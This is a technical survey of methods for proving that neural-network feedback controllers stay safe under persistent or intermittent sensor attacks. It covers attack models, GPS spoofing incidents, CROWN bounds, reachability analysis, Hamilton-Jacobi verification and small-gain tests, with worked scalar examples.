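# Verifying learned controllers against persistent and intermittent sensor attacks

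## Controllers, sensors and the attacks considered

A feedback controller steers a physical system by repeatedly reading sensors and using the readings to choose an action. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule for choosing actions themselves. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error, and the rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. In reinforcement learning, a common form of trial and error, a training program adjusts the weights so that the actions earn a high total reward. Neural networks can respond badly to tiny, well-chosen changes in their input, and outsiders can sometimes access the sensors that supply a controller's input. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have therefore tried to prove what the physical system will do when the readings are wrong.

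### The closed loop

The physical system is the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that determine how it moves next, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. At each time step t the policy π, which is the learned rule, turns an observation y(t) into an action u(t), and the plant moves to a new state. An attacker adds an error w(t) to the observation. In symbols:

y(t) = x(t) + w(t)
u(t) = π(y(t))
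x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here f stands for the plant's equations. The attack bound ε is the largest size w(t) may have at any time step. The plant and policy together form the closed loop.

The attacker never changes the state x directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position and drives into a wall because the position is wrong. The paper distinguishes this from an older problem in which the policy receives the true state and the adversary changes how the plant responds, for instance by altering a mass or a length. Ordinary models of noisy sensing do not fit either, because they give each observation a fixed probability, which an attacker need not follow. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)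 lists five possible targets for an adversary. An observation attack tampers with only one of them, the observations, and leaves the environment, rewards, actions and policy alone.

The equation y = x + w assumes that the sensors measure the whole state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) uses a more general form, in which the sensors may measure only some combinations of the state variables. If the policy needs a finite history of readings, the paper adds that history to the state.

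### How a small error grows

When an altered photograph causes an image classifier to mislabel it, the error does not affect the next input. Most verification methods for neural networks address this open-loop setting, as *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out. In a closed loop, a wrong action changes the plant's state, which affects the next observation, and the attacker adds a new error to that observation. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, adds that any looseness in a bound on the network's output also carries over into the next step's input and accumulates.

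A plant with a single state variable is enough to show the effect. Let

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t),

so that without control any deviation from the target, x = 0, grows by 10 percent per step. Take the policy u = −0.6y. Substituting y = x + w gives

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6(x(t) + w(t)) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t).

With no attack, the deviation halves at every step. If the system starts at rest, x(0) = 0, and the attacker holds w at −ε, the first false reading moves the state to 0.6ε. The loop then halves that deviation and the second false reading adds another 0.6ε, giving 0.9ε. The next two values are 1.05ε and 1.125ε. The sum 0.6ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) approaches 1.2ε but never exceeds it, so feedback doubles the effect of a single false reading. No other attack sequence produces a larger deviation, because an error made k steps before the latest one has weight 0.6 × 0.5^k, and the weighted sum is largest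 when every error has magnitude ε and the same sign.

A policy that is less sensitive to its readings is not necessarily safer, because the effect of one reading on one action does not determine how far the plant can deviate. With u = −0.2y, one false reading displaces the state by only 0.2ε, but the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.2w(t), in which old errors decay slowly, and the worst deviation rises to 2ε. With u = −2y, the loop becomes x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) − 2w(t). Under a constant error of size ε, the deviation settles at about 1.05ε, but an attacker who flips the sign of the error at every step can push it towards 20ε.

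### Where false readings come from

GPS is the best-documented source of false sensor readings. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate, or spoof, them. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a June 2013 test on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, carried out with the captain's cooperation. The researchers made the ship's apparent position drift sideways at half a metre per second, as an ocean current might. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned track, and his corrections carried the real ship away from it. Once the offset reached 200 metres, the researchers raised the drift speed to two metres per second, and they stopped the drift at roughly 700 metres. They later ran a spoofing detector of their own design on the ship's logs, and it missed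 the slow stage.

A person closed that loop by conventional steering, but the mechanism is the one in the equations above. The bound ε limits the size of the error but not how fast it drifts. In the experiment, the false position never moved faster than two metres per second, yet ε would have to be about 700 metres to cover the whole attack.

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote, nobody had confirmed a malicious case of spoofing. It has since become routine near war zones, mostly because armed forces use it against drones and missiles. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), which draws on data that an aviation consultancy gave the BBC, reports 59,447 cases in the Baltic region in 2025, up from 17,243 the year before. At sea, a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 hot spots, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF,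 an advocacy group for backup navigation systems. Many of the position errors are very large. One military aircraft over Estonia appeared to be 300 kilometres away, moving slowly over a lake near Saint Petersburg. A guarantee for small ε does not cover an error that large, but a crude plausibility check might catch it. Small-ε guarantees matter for errors that can pass such a check, like the early stage of the yacht's slow drift.

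An attacker can also alter the camera image that a policy takes as input. Sensor errors can also come from ordinary faults. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose, the unit switched to estimating position from compass and speed, and the ship was 31 kilometres off course by the time it ran aground near Nantucket. A proof that covers every sensor error up to ε applies whether the error comes from a fault or an attack.

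### Limits on the attacker

If w can take any value at any time, the observation carries no information and there is nothing useful to prove. Every guarantee therefore assumes a limit on w, and the literature uses three kinds.

**Size of each error.** Usually, no coordinate of w(t) may exceed ε. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, call ε the perturbation budget and note that papers measure it with different norms, which are ways of turning a list of errors into a single size. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the bound applies to raw sensor values, before the policy rescales them, so a value of ε can't be carried over directly from one robot to another.

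An attack under this rule is persistent if it may act at every step forever. Wang and colleagues stress that this allows much stronger attacks than an older assumption in control theory, which bounds the total energy of the error, the sum of its squares over all time. An attack with finite energy has to fade away, while a persistent one can stay at full strength.

**Number or timing of attacked steps.** An intermittent attack acts only at some steps. The attacker may choose those steps, or a stated rule may restrict them. The error at those steps may still have to stay within ε. In the scalar example, an attacker limited to every second step can reach at most 0.8ε, compared with 1.2ε for a persistent attacker.

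Sometimes it is enough to limit an attack's timing, with no bound on its size. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, study an attacker who jams the communication channels, so that the plant keeps running on the last action it received. In the notation here, w is then the gap between the last state the controller received and the present one, and it can widen for as long as the jamming lasts. De Persis and Tesi require the total time jammed up to time t to stay below κ + t/τ, where κ is a fixed allowance and 1/τ limits the long-run fraction of time jammed. They assume no random pattern, because an intelligent attacker would not keep to one. Earlier work that they cite instead caps the number of jammed steps over a fixed horizon. The scalar plant shows why such rules can work. Suppose the action is zero whenever a reading fails to arrive. Each jammed step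 then multiplies the state by 1.1 and each clean step halves it, so one clean step more than undoes seven jammed ones (1.1^7 × 0.5 is about 0.97).

**Number of falsified sensors.** The attacker controls a few sensors and can make them report anything, while the rest are unaffected. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) showed that, for linear plants, a controller is guaranteed to recover the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still uses the same model.

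These limits are not interchangeable. For example, a proof that covers errors of at most ε on every sensor does not cover a single sensor whose error is far larger than ε.

The attacker's knowledge matters in experiments but not in proofs. *MDRC* (2026), a paper on learned traffic-signal control, tests random noise, errors designed by querying the policy, and sensors lost to damage or jamming. The attacker in the demonstration-guided paper needs only recordings of the task done safely, which they use to train a stand-in for the policy. They then use it to find damaging sensor errors. A test result holds only for the attack tested, while a certificate (a mathematical object whose checked properties prove a claim about the closed loop) covers every w within the stated limit, however the attacker found it.

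### What a proof can promise

**Bounded state.** Wang and colleagues require a limit on |x(t)| that holds at every t ≥ 0 and for every error sequence within the bound, with similar limits on y and u. The standard tool is an invariant set, which the state never leaves once inside. In the scalar example, the interval from −1.2ε to 1.2ε is invariant, because if |x| ≤ 1.2ε and |w| ≤ ε, then |0.5x − 0.6w| ≤ 0.6ε + 0.6ε = 1.2ε. A state that starts in this interval therefore stays there at all times under every attack within the bound.

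**Stability.** De Persis and Tesi use exponential stability, a strong form in which ‖x(t)‖ ≤ αe^(−βt)‖x(0)‖ for some positive constants α and β, so the state converges exactly to the target. The scalar loop has this property without an attack. Under a persistent attack, a loop generally cannot have it, whatever the policy. The attacker can report 0 whenever the true state is within ε of the target, so that the policy always outputs π(0) there. If π(0) is not zero, it pushes the plant off the target even when the reading is correct. If π(0) is zero, the plant receives no correction, and its own 10 percent growth increases any small deviation until it exceeds ε. The exception is a plant that settles without control, combined with a policy that ignores small readings.

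What survives is input-to-state stability: the state settles to within a distance that depends on the size of the error. For the example,

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t |x(0)| + 1.2ε.

The first term, which carries the effect of the starting point, fades over time, while the second term stays. *Robust Stabilization of Resource Limited Networked Control Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attack* (2019) gives the general definition and the usual certificate for it, a Lyapunov function, which is a positive function V of the state that falls along every trajectory. With errors present, V has to fall only when the state is large compared with the error. In the example, V = |x| gives V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −0.5|x(t)| + 0.6|w(t)|, so V falls whenever |x(t)| exceeds 1.2ε. Wang and colleagues argue that under persistent attack it matters little whether one proves boundedness or stability, since both leave a finite,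 nonzero deviation. That is fair for the long run, but a bound alone does not show that a plant that starts far away comes back.

To prove safety over a finite time, the analyst computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time under any allowed attack, and checks that it avoids the dangerous states up to some final step. Everett also uses these sets to show that a system ends up in a goal region. The guarantee does not cover later steps. If the scalar example starts anywhere within ε of the target, the state can reach 1.1ε after one step, 1.15ε after two and 1.175ε after three, so a safety limit of 1.16ε holds for two steps but can be exceeded at the third. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in practice with the cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole. Many trained policies earned a perfect reward over the training horizon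 but became unstable when the simulation ran longer.

**Minimum reward.** Zhang and colleagues define the value of a policy under attack as the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted, when the attacker picks the most damaging false reading from an allowed set around each true state. A lower bound on that value guarantees only average performance, so a policy can meet it and still crash occasionally, unless the reward penalizes crashes very heavily.

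### Why random noise is a poor test

Simulating the loop with random errors up to ε takes less computation than a proof and can show that a loop is unsafe, but a run without failures shows only that the sequences drawn were harmless. In the scalar example, independent errors drawn uniformly between −ε and ε give a deviation with a standard deviation of 0.4ε. The deviation comes within 1 percent of the true worst case, 1.2ε, only if the latest error is nearly as large as allowed, the one before it is almost as large and has the same sign, and so on back through seven steps. Random errors do this at fewer than one step in twenty million, whereas an attacker can do it in seven steps by holding w at −ε. Random simulation is even less likely to expose the danger in the policy u = −2y, which comes from errors that alternate in sign at full strength, because random draws rarely sustain that pattern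 for long. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of gap between random noise and a designed attack on the cart-pole.

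## Bounding the network's output and the states the system can reach

In the scalar example, algebra was enough to find the worst attack because the policy was a single multiplication. A neural network has no formula that simple, and random simulation is likely to miss the worst case. Verification tools therefore work with whole sets of values. They first bound the actions the network can output when the observation lies anywhere within ε of the true state. They then compute which states the plant can reach under those actions.

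Computing these sets exactly usually takes too long, so the tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger set contains no dangerous states, neither does the true one. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never labels an unsafe system safe. It may still fail to prove a safe system safe, because the larger set can include dangerous states that the system never enters. The gap between what is true of a system and what a sound method can prove about it is called conservatism.

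### Bounds on a single action

A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often relu(z) = max(0, z). Weighted sums are easy to bound, but each relu whose input can take either sign splits the problem into two cases, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check one by one. Computing exact bounds for relu networks is NP-complete, as Everett notes, and is often too slow to be practical even for networks of reasonable size.

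Interval propagation is the cheapest alternative. It pushes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. Take the tiny network

u = relu(y + 1) − relu(y),

and suppose that the true state lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and that ε = 0.1, so that y lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Then relu(y + 1) lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and relu(y) lies between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting one range from the other puts u between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.4 − 0 = 1.4.

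The true range of u is a fifth as wide, from 0.8 to 1.0, because u equals y + 1 when y is negative and 1 otherwise. Interval propagation gets a lower bound of 0.4 by using y = −0.2 in one term and y = 0.4 in the other, but y can't have both values in a single observation.

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this mistake by keeping y as a symbol. It encloses each relu between two straight lines. If the input z always has the same sign, relu(z) is exactly z or exactly 0. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, then

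αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, y + 1 is always positive, so relu(y + 1) = y + 1. For relu(y), l = −0.2 and h = 0.4, and the upper line is (2/3)(y + 0.2). Because relu(y) enters u with a minus sign, its upper line gives the lower bound on u:

u ≥ (y + 1) − (2/3)(y + 0.2) = y/3 + 13/15.

This is smallest at y = −0.2, where it equals 0.8. The lower line gives u ≤ (y + 1) − αy, which becomes u ≤ 1 when α = 1. The linear bounds are therefore 0.8 and 1.0, and both are exact. With α = 0, the upper bound would be 1.4, no better than the interval bound.

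In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output to the input, layer by layer, using the sign of each coefficient to decide which line to substitute. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the amount of computation to that needed for a gradient. CROWN also needs the range of each relu's input, which the verifier can get by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that relu. Similar lines exist for sines, products and quotients, so a single calculation can cover the plant's equations as well as the policy.

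Linear bounds are rarely exact on a realistic network, but they tighten as the range of inputs narrows. Branch and bound uses this by cutting the input range into pieces, bounding each piece, and cutting again wherever the bound is still too loose. In the example, a cut at y = 0 removes the only kink, and linear bounds are then exact on both sides for any permitted α. Interval bounds improve much less because they still don't account for the cancellation between y = 0 and y = 0.4. A piece of width s there gives bounds of 1 − s and 1 + s, so getting within 0.01 of the true value on that side would take 40 pieces.

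The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. The α refers to adjustable slopes, which the tool tunes to tighten the bound, and the β to a technique that splits cases on the sign of a single ReLU's input. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that first searches for a counterexample with gradient descent. If the search finds none, the tool tries one pass of linear bounds before it starts cutting the input range. A common rule is to cut along the coordinate with the largest product of bound slope and range width. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the tool reaches a result, it returns "unknown". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on this year's contest, which compares such tools on shared benchmarks and standard hardware, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP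 2026)*.

### From actions to reachable sets

A bound on the action gives a bound on the next state, and repeating the calculation gives a reachable set for every step up to some horizon. The obvious method is to compute the range of possible actions and then assume that any possible state can occur with any possible action. This is sound, but the resulting bounds can be extremely loose.

In the scalar loop x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with u = −0.6(x + w) and |w| ≤ ε, treating the state and action as independent makes a stable system look unstable. If |x| ≤ r, the action's magnitude can be as large as 0.6(r + ε). Adding this to the largest value of 1.1|x| gives a next bound of 1.1r + 0.6(r + ε) = 1.7r + 0.6ε, but the true bound is 0.5r + 0.6ε. The looser bound pairs the largest positive state with the largest positive action, although the policy pushes the other way. Starting from r = ε, the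 computed bounds are 2.3ε, 4.51ε and 8.27ε after one, two and three steps, but the state can reach only 1.175ε by the third.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this by keeping the lines that CROWN produces. Suppose that the upper line for the policy is Ψy + c. Substituting y = x + w into a plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with B positive, gives

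x(t+1) ≤ (A + BΨ)x(t) + BΨw(t) + Bc.

The method adds the two effects of x before looking for the worst case. In the scalar loop, Ψ is −0.6, so x gets the correct coefficient, 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. With several state variables, the method solves one small linear program for each face of the next set, or uses a closed-form formula if the current set is a box.

The paper describes the sensor error as noise from an unknown distribution with known limits. Its bounds use the worst value within those limits at every step, so they also hold against an attacker who chooses each error. They cover a persistent attack up to the horizon and any intermittent attack with the same ε, since the error w can be zero at any step.

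Everett and colleagues compared several methods over five steps on a plant whose state is a position and a speed. The policy had two layers of five units each, and there was no sensor error. Excess area in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one.

| Method | Network and plant | Time (seconds) | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
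| CROWN bounds on the action | separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Intervals, splitting guided by simulation | separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP (linear bounds) | together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 parts | together | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP (semidefinite programming) | together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 parts | together | 670.26 | 12 |

Analysing the network and plant together reduces the excess area about 400-fold with no extra computation. The excess area after five steps is still 1,590, which is very large for such a simple system.

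### The wrapping effect

Much of the remaining excess comes from describing each reachable set by a simple shape, such as a box. The true set after one step is usually not a box, so a tool that uses boxes must enclose it in one. The next step starts from that whole box, including corners that no trajectory can reach, and the tool must enclose the result in another box. Researchers call the resulting growth the wrapping effect.

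Overestimation can build up even without a network or an attacker. For example, a plant might rotate its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each coordinate. An upright box must extend √2 units to contain the rotated square, and boxing the result again at each step multiplies the extent by √2 each time. After eight steps, the state has rotated 360 degrees and the true set is the original square, but the computed box extends (√2)^8 = 16 units, so its area is 256 times the true area.

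Splitting the initial set helps because each small part produces a small box. If the tool divides the square into n² equal cells, with n along each side, the boxes for all the cells together extend 1 + 15/n units after eight steps. That is 16 units without splitting, 4.75 with 16 cells and 2 with 225. Each additional state variable that the tool divides multiplies the number of cells by n.

Splitting the initial set helps less against a persistent attack, because the attacker adds fresh uncertainty at every step. If false readings can push the rotating state by up to 0.1 in each coordinate per step, they can displace it by at most 0.97 in either coordinate over eight steps, but repeated wrapping raises the computed bound to 3.62, however finely the tool divides the initial square. Dividing the error range as well would produce new combinations at each step. Flexible shapes address the problem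 more directly. Everett and colleagues found that polygons with more sides gave smaller sets, but computing time rose in proportion to the number of sides. Other tools use zonotopes, which are shapes with parallel opposite faces, or Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the remaining error.

The choice of which cells to split also matters. Simulation-guided methods, which Everett describes, first simulate a sample of trajectories and stop refining any cell whose computed set already lies inside the range of the samples. *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 paper on nonlinear systems, applies branch and bound to the entire loop. Its definition of a verification problem includes a set of allowed perturbations, a finite horizon and unsafe states that may differ from step to step. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the initial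 states into cells and searches each one for a failure before attempting a proof. A single failing trajectory marks the whole cell unsafe, even if some of its states are safe, so the region that remains contains only states proven safe.

Set-based methods can handle large plants when the equations are linear. Everett and colleagues computed reachable sets for a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. For a six-state drone with sensor errors of up to 0.001 and plant disturbances of up to 0.005, they needed 0.11 seconds to cover 12 steps (1.2 seconds of flight). The errors were small and the flight was short, and they list the build-up of approximation error over many steps as an open problem.

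### Working backwards from failure

A designer often wants to know which starting states are safe, but a forward calculation checks only one initial set at a time. A backward calculation starts from a target set of dangerous states and finds every state that can lead to it. Running a network in reverse is hard because a ReLU output of zero could have come from any negative input, and many weight matrices have no inverse. Everett and colleagues work around this by first finding every state from which some permitted action leads to the target set, then using CROWN bounds within that region. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) extends backward analysis to nonlinear plants. It computes one set that contains all the states leading to the target and another that contains only such states, and combines these with forward analysis. The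 combination significantly outperformed earlier tools on the paper's benchmarks.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes a different route and does not store a shape at all. It assigns a number to every state on a grid. Let l(x) be a function that is positive at acceptable states and zero or negative at failures, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system will encounter between time t and the horizon T if the attacker chooses the errors as harmfully as possible. In discrete time, the calculation starts at the end, with V(x, T) = l(x), and works back:

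V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over |w| ≤ ε of V(f(x, π(x + w)), t + 1) }.

The states with V ≤ 0 at the start form the backward reachable tube. The attacker can force a failure before the horizon from any of these states, and the system stays safe until then from all others.

For the scalar loop, let failure mean |x| ≥ 1.16ε, so that l(x) = 1.16ε − |x|. The worst error moves the state to a distance of 0.5|x| + 0.6ε from the target. With one step left, the attacker can therefore force a failure from any state with |x| ≥ 1.12ε. With two, three and four steps left, the threshold falls to 1.04ε, 0.88ε and 0.56ε. With five steps left, no state is safe, not even the target. If the failure limit were above 1.2ε, the tube would never extend beyond the failure states, because the interval from −1.2ε to 1.2ε is invariant. A safe result over a finite horizon does not show whether the system would also be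 safe over a longer one.

In continuous time the recursion becomes a differential equation,

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0.

The term H, called the Hamiltonian, is the lowest rate of change in V that the opponent can produce by choosing the error.

### RoVer-CoRe

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually describes a game in which a controller that sees the true state picks the best action and a disturbance picks the worst response. Adding sensor errors to the disturbance does not correctly model a sensor attack, because the calculation would still let the controller respond to the true state.

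Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, remove the controller's choice. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, takes a controller that is already fixed and joins it to the plant and the state estimator. The only remaining inputs are the perception error and any disturbance to the plant, and the opponent chooses both. If x̂ = x + e is the state estimate, perception error e plays exactly the role that w plays in an observation attack. Standard Hamilton-Jacobi software can then solve the problem, with

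H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d),

where d is the disturbance. The method checks a given controller and doesn't find the best one under false readings.

For a simple controller, Lin and colleagues calculate this minimum exactly, so the solution also gives the error sequence that causes each failure. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the action at each grid state over all observations within the error bound, and let the opponent choose any action between those bounds. This overestimates the reachable states much less than combining the full range of states with the full range of actions, because each action bound applies to a single state, and in the scalar loop it would lose no precision.

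In the first case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a short formula converts these estimates into a turning rate. The system fails if the aircraft strays 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues ran the estimator on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. For each coverage c, they set error bounds wide enough to contain a fraction c of those errors, then solved for the value function over 20 seconds. Each solution took at most two seconds on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points. The aircraft's starting state was provably safe up to a coverage of 0.9968.

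At a coverage of 0.997, the original controller was unsafe, but controllers with other settings remained safe. Controllers that reacted too strongly to sideways position failed by overcorrecting when the position estimate was wrong. Those that reacted too strongly to heading drifted off the runway while their estimates showed them aligned with the centreline.

The coverage figure comes from test data and is not a proved bound on perception error. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway if every error lies within the stated bounds, but 0.32 percent of the test errors did not. As an illustration, if the camera supplied ten images a second and errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47 percent chance of containing at least one error outside the bounds. Errors in successive images are not independent, and a single large error may not cause a failure, but the calculation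 shows that 0.9968 is not the probability of a safe run. Real images may also differ from simulated ones, and an attacker who alters an image is not limited to errors that appeared in a test set.

The second study concerns a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. In darkness, the error bound grows every second by 0.1 metres in each position coordinate and 0.02 radians in heading. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. The researchers checked a controller that plans ahead and stores its actions on a grid, as well as a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's output on a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and solving for the value function took about 20 seconds. The network's unsafe tubes were consistently larger than the original controller's, partly because the network imitates the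 controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose.

Lin and colleagues also tested the original controller by simulating 10,000 trajectories with random errors from every grid state. This test missed many states from which RoVer-CoRe found a collision, even though the estimated unsafe region stopped changing after about a tenth of the samples. They then used the value function to calculate how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and built a rule that switches on the lights before that time runs out.

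An appendix compares RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used set-propagation tool, using the same network on a rover with one obstacle and fixed error bounds of half a metre and 0.1 radians. The unsafe tubes from NNV 2.0 had 1.9 times the volume of those from RoVer-CoRe at a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times the volume at 2.5 seconds, so NNV 2.0 proved fewer states safe. The widening gap is consistent with the wrapping effect, since NNV 2.0 drew a new box around its set at every step. A setting that avoids these boxes reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so fast that longer horizons were infeasible. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a GPU, so the difference in speed reflects both hardware and method.

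The grid solver's tighter bounds are practical only for systems with few state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Storing one number per point for six variables would take about four terabytes. A grid solver also approximates the value function between grid points, so a rigorous proof would need a bound on that numerical error.

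### Faster reachability in 2026

Recent work with larger plants has gone back to propagating sets, but with calculations that suit GPUs. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe a tool called DiffReach that stores a reachable set as

c + Az + I,

where c is a centre, the entries of z range over fixed intervals, the matrix A records how the state variables move together, and the interval I contains everything that the linear part leaves out. CROWN bounds take the same form if the upper and lower lines share a slope. The tool can therefore pass a set from the plant to the network and back without reducing it to a box in between, as earlier combinations of the two techniques did.

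On a network with three layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a CROWN method that propagates bounds across all time steps together, and its reachable sets were only slightly larger. For six drones with a combined 72 state variables, it computed reachable sets for 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, these sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the range of 100,000 simulated trajectories. The bounds were looser for a 10-joint robot arm, where the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip was 0.84, against 0.48 in simulation. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced the computed range only to 0.74.

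The calculation is also differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how a small change in a network's weights or a planned action would change the size of the reachable set. In one test, splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the volume of the sets from 91.9 to 27.6, while 20 rounds of gradient-based refinement reduced it to 18.2. The refinement took 0.11 seconds, compared with 0.005 for splitting. Training can also penalise large reachable sets, which favours networks with tighter bounds. A planner built on DiffReach ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block.

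Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended a drone controller's run to five times its original length, the sets grew without limit in 42 percent of cases. Splitting reduced that to 24 percent. Their formulation also puts the uncertainty in the initial state and adds no new sensor error at each step. Widening the interval I by ε each time the policy reads the state would cover a persistent attack but also make the sets grow faster.

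Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, control systems with up to 168 state variables at up to 67 updates a second. They replace the nonlinear plant with a linear approximation around a planned trajectory, because sets are easy to propagate through linear equations, and treat the approximation error as an extra disturbance. For example, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of less than 0.0014 when θ is within 0.2 radians of zero. Many real-time planners ignore this error and so lose their safety guarantee. Fang and colleagues bound it using the plant's second derivatives. Standard methods use the worst value of each derivative over the whole region around the trajectory. The new method moves away from the trajectory one coordinate at a time and evaluates each derivative only over the part of the region that it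 needs. When the region is symmetric, the resulting bound is never looser than the standard one. As it stands, the guarantee does not cover false observations, because the controller reads the true state and the disturbance acts on the plant.

All of these methods need a model of the plant, and a proof about the model applies to the real machine only if the model's errors stay within bounds. RoVer-CoRe can include these errors in the disturbance d if their maximum size is known. DiffReach can use a neural network trained on data as the plant model, and its guarantee then applies to that learned model. Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin for model error through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses separate data to set bounds that hold with a chosen probability. The guarantee for the real machine would then no longer cover every case, and the chosen probability would hold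 only if new conditions resemble those in the data.

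## Proving that the state stays bounded under an attack that never stops

A reachable set computed for 50 steps does not cover later steps, so a guarantee against a persistent attack needs limits that the system can never cross. *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang et al., 2020) shows how to compute such limits for a neural network in a feedback loop. The method combines bounds on the network's output, such as those from CROWN, with the small-gain test, a much older calculation from control theory.

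### The small-gain test

The small-gain test treats the plant and the policy as two amplifiers in a loop. If the plant amplifies actions by at most g and the policy amplifies readings by at most γ, a disturbance is multiplied by at most gγ each time it goes around the loop. When gγ is below 1, each pass adds less than the one before, and the total stays finite.

For an attacker who is limited at each step, the right measure of g is the peak gain. To find it, an engineer applies a single action of size 1, records how far it moves every later reading, and adds up the magnitudes. Take the plant

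x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t),

which settles without any control. One unit of action moves the state by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, so the peak gain is 2. If the plant starts at rest and no action exceeds ū in magnitude, the state can never go beyond 2ū.

The policy's gain γ is the largest value of |π(y)|/|y|. It usually comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If Y is the largest reading up to some time, the largest action is at most γY, and these actions can move the state by at most gγY. The attacker adds at most ε to the reading, so

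Y ≤ ε + gγY, which gives Y ≤ ε/(1 − gγ) if gγ < 1.

With ε = 0.1 and a policy gain of 0.4, the product is 0.8. The reading then stays within 0.5 and the state within 0.4.

Suppose the policy's output is at most the smaller of 0.6|y| and 0.3. Its gain can be 0.6, which makes the product 1.2, so the test fails. No method that uses only the gain could prove that the state stays bounded, because u = 0.6y has the same gain and makes the loop x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.6w(t), in which deviations grow forever. The cap of 0.3 rules out that policy, but the gain doesn't include the cap. A local version of the test measures γ only over a limited range of readings and then checks that the readings stay in that range. It doesn't help here, because the ratio of output to reading can be 0.6 even for the smallest readings.

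A real plant never matches its model exactly, so Wang and colleagues add a second ring for model error. A block Δ takes in a signal α, typically the state and action, and returns a correction δ to the plant's next state, with |δ| at most γ_Δ times the largest |α| so far. Writing g with two subscripts for the peak gain from the second signal to the first, the test has two conditions:

γ_Δ g_αδ < 1,
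γ [ g_yu + γ_Δ g_yδ g_αu / (1 − γ_Δ g_αδ) ] < 1.

The first test requires the model-error ring to settle on its own. The second is the original test with a larger plant gain, because actions can now also affect the sensors through the model error.

### From a gain to an invariant set

Wang and colleagues replace the ratio with direct limits on the output. Leaving model error aside, their theorem needs two numbers, ȳ for the readings and ū for the actions, that satisfy

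1. |π(y)| ≤ ū whenever |y| ≤ ȳ, and
2. ε + gū ≤ ȳ.

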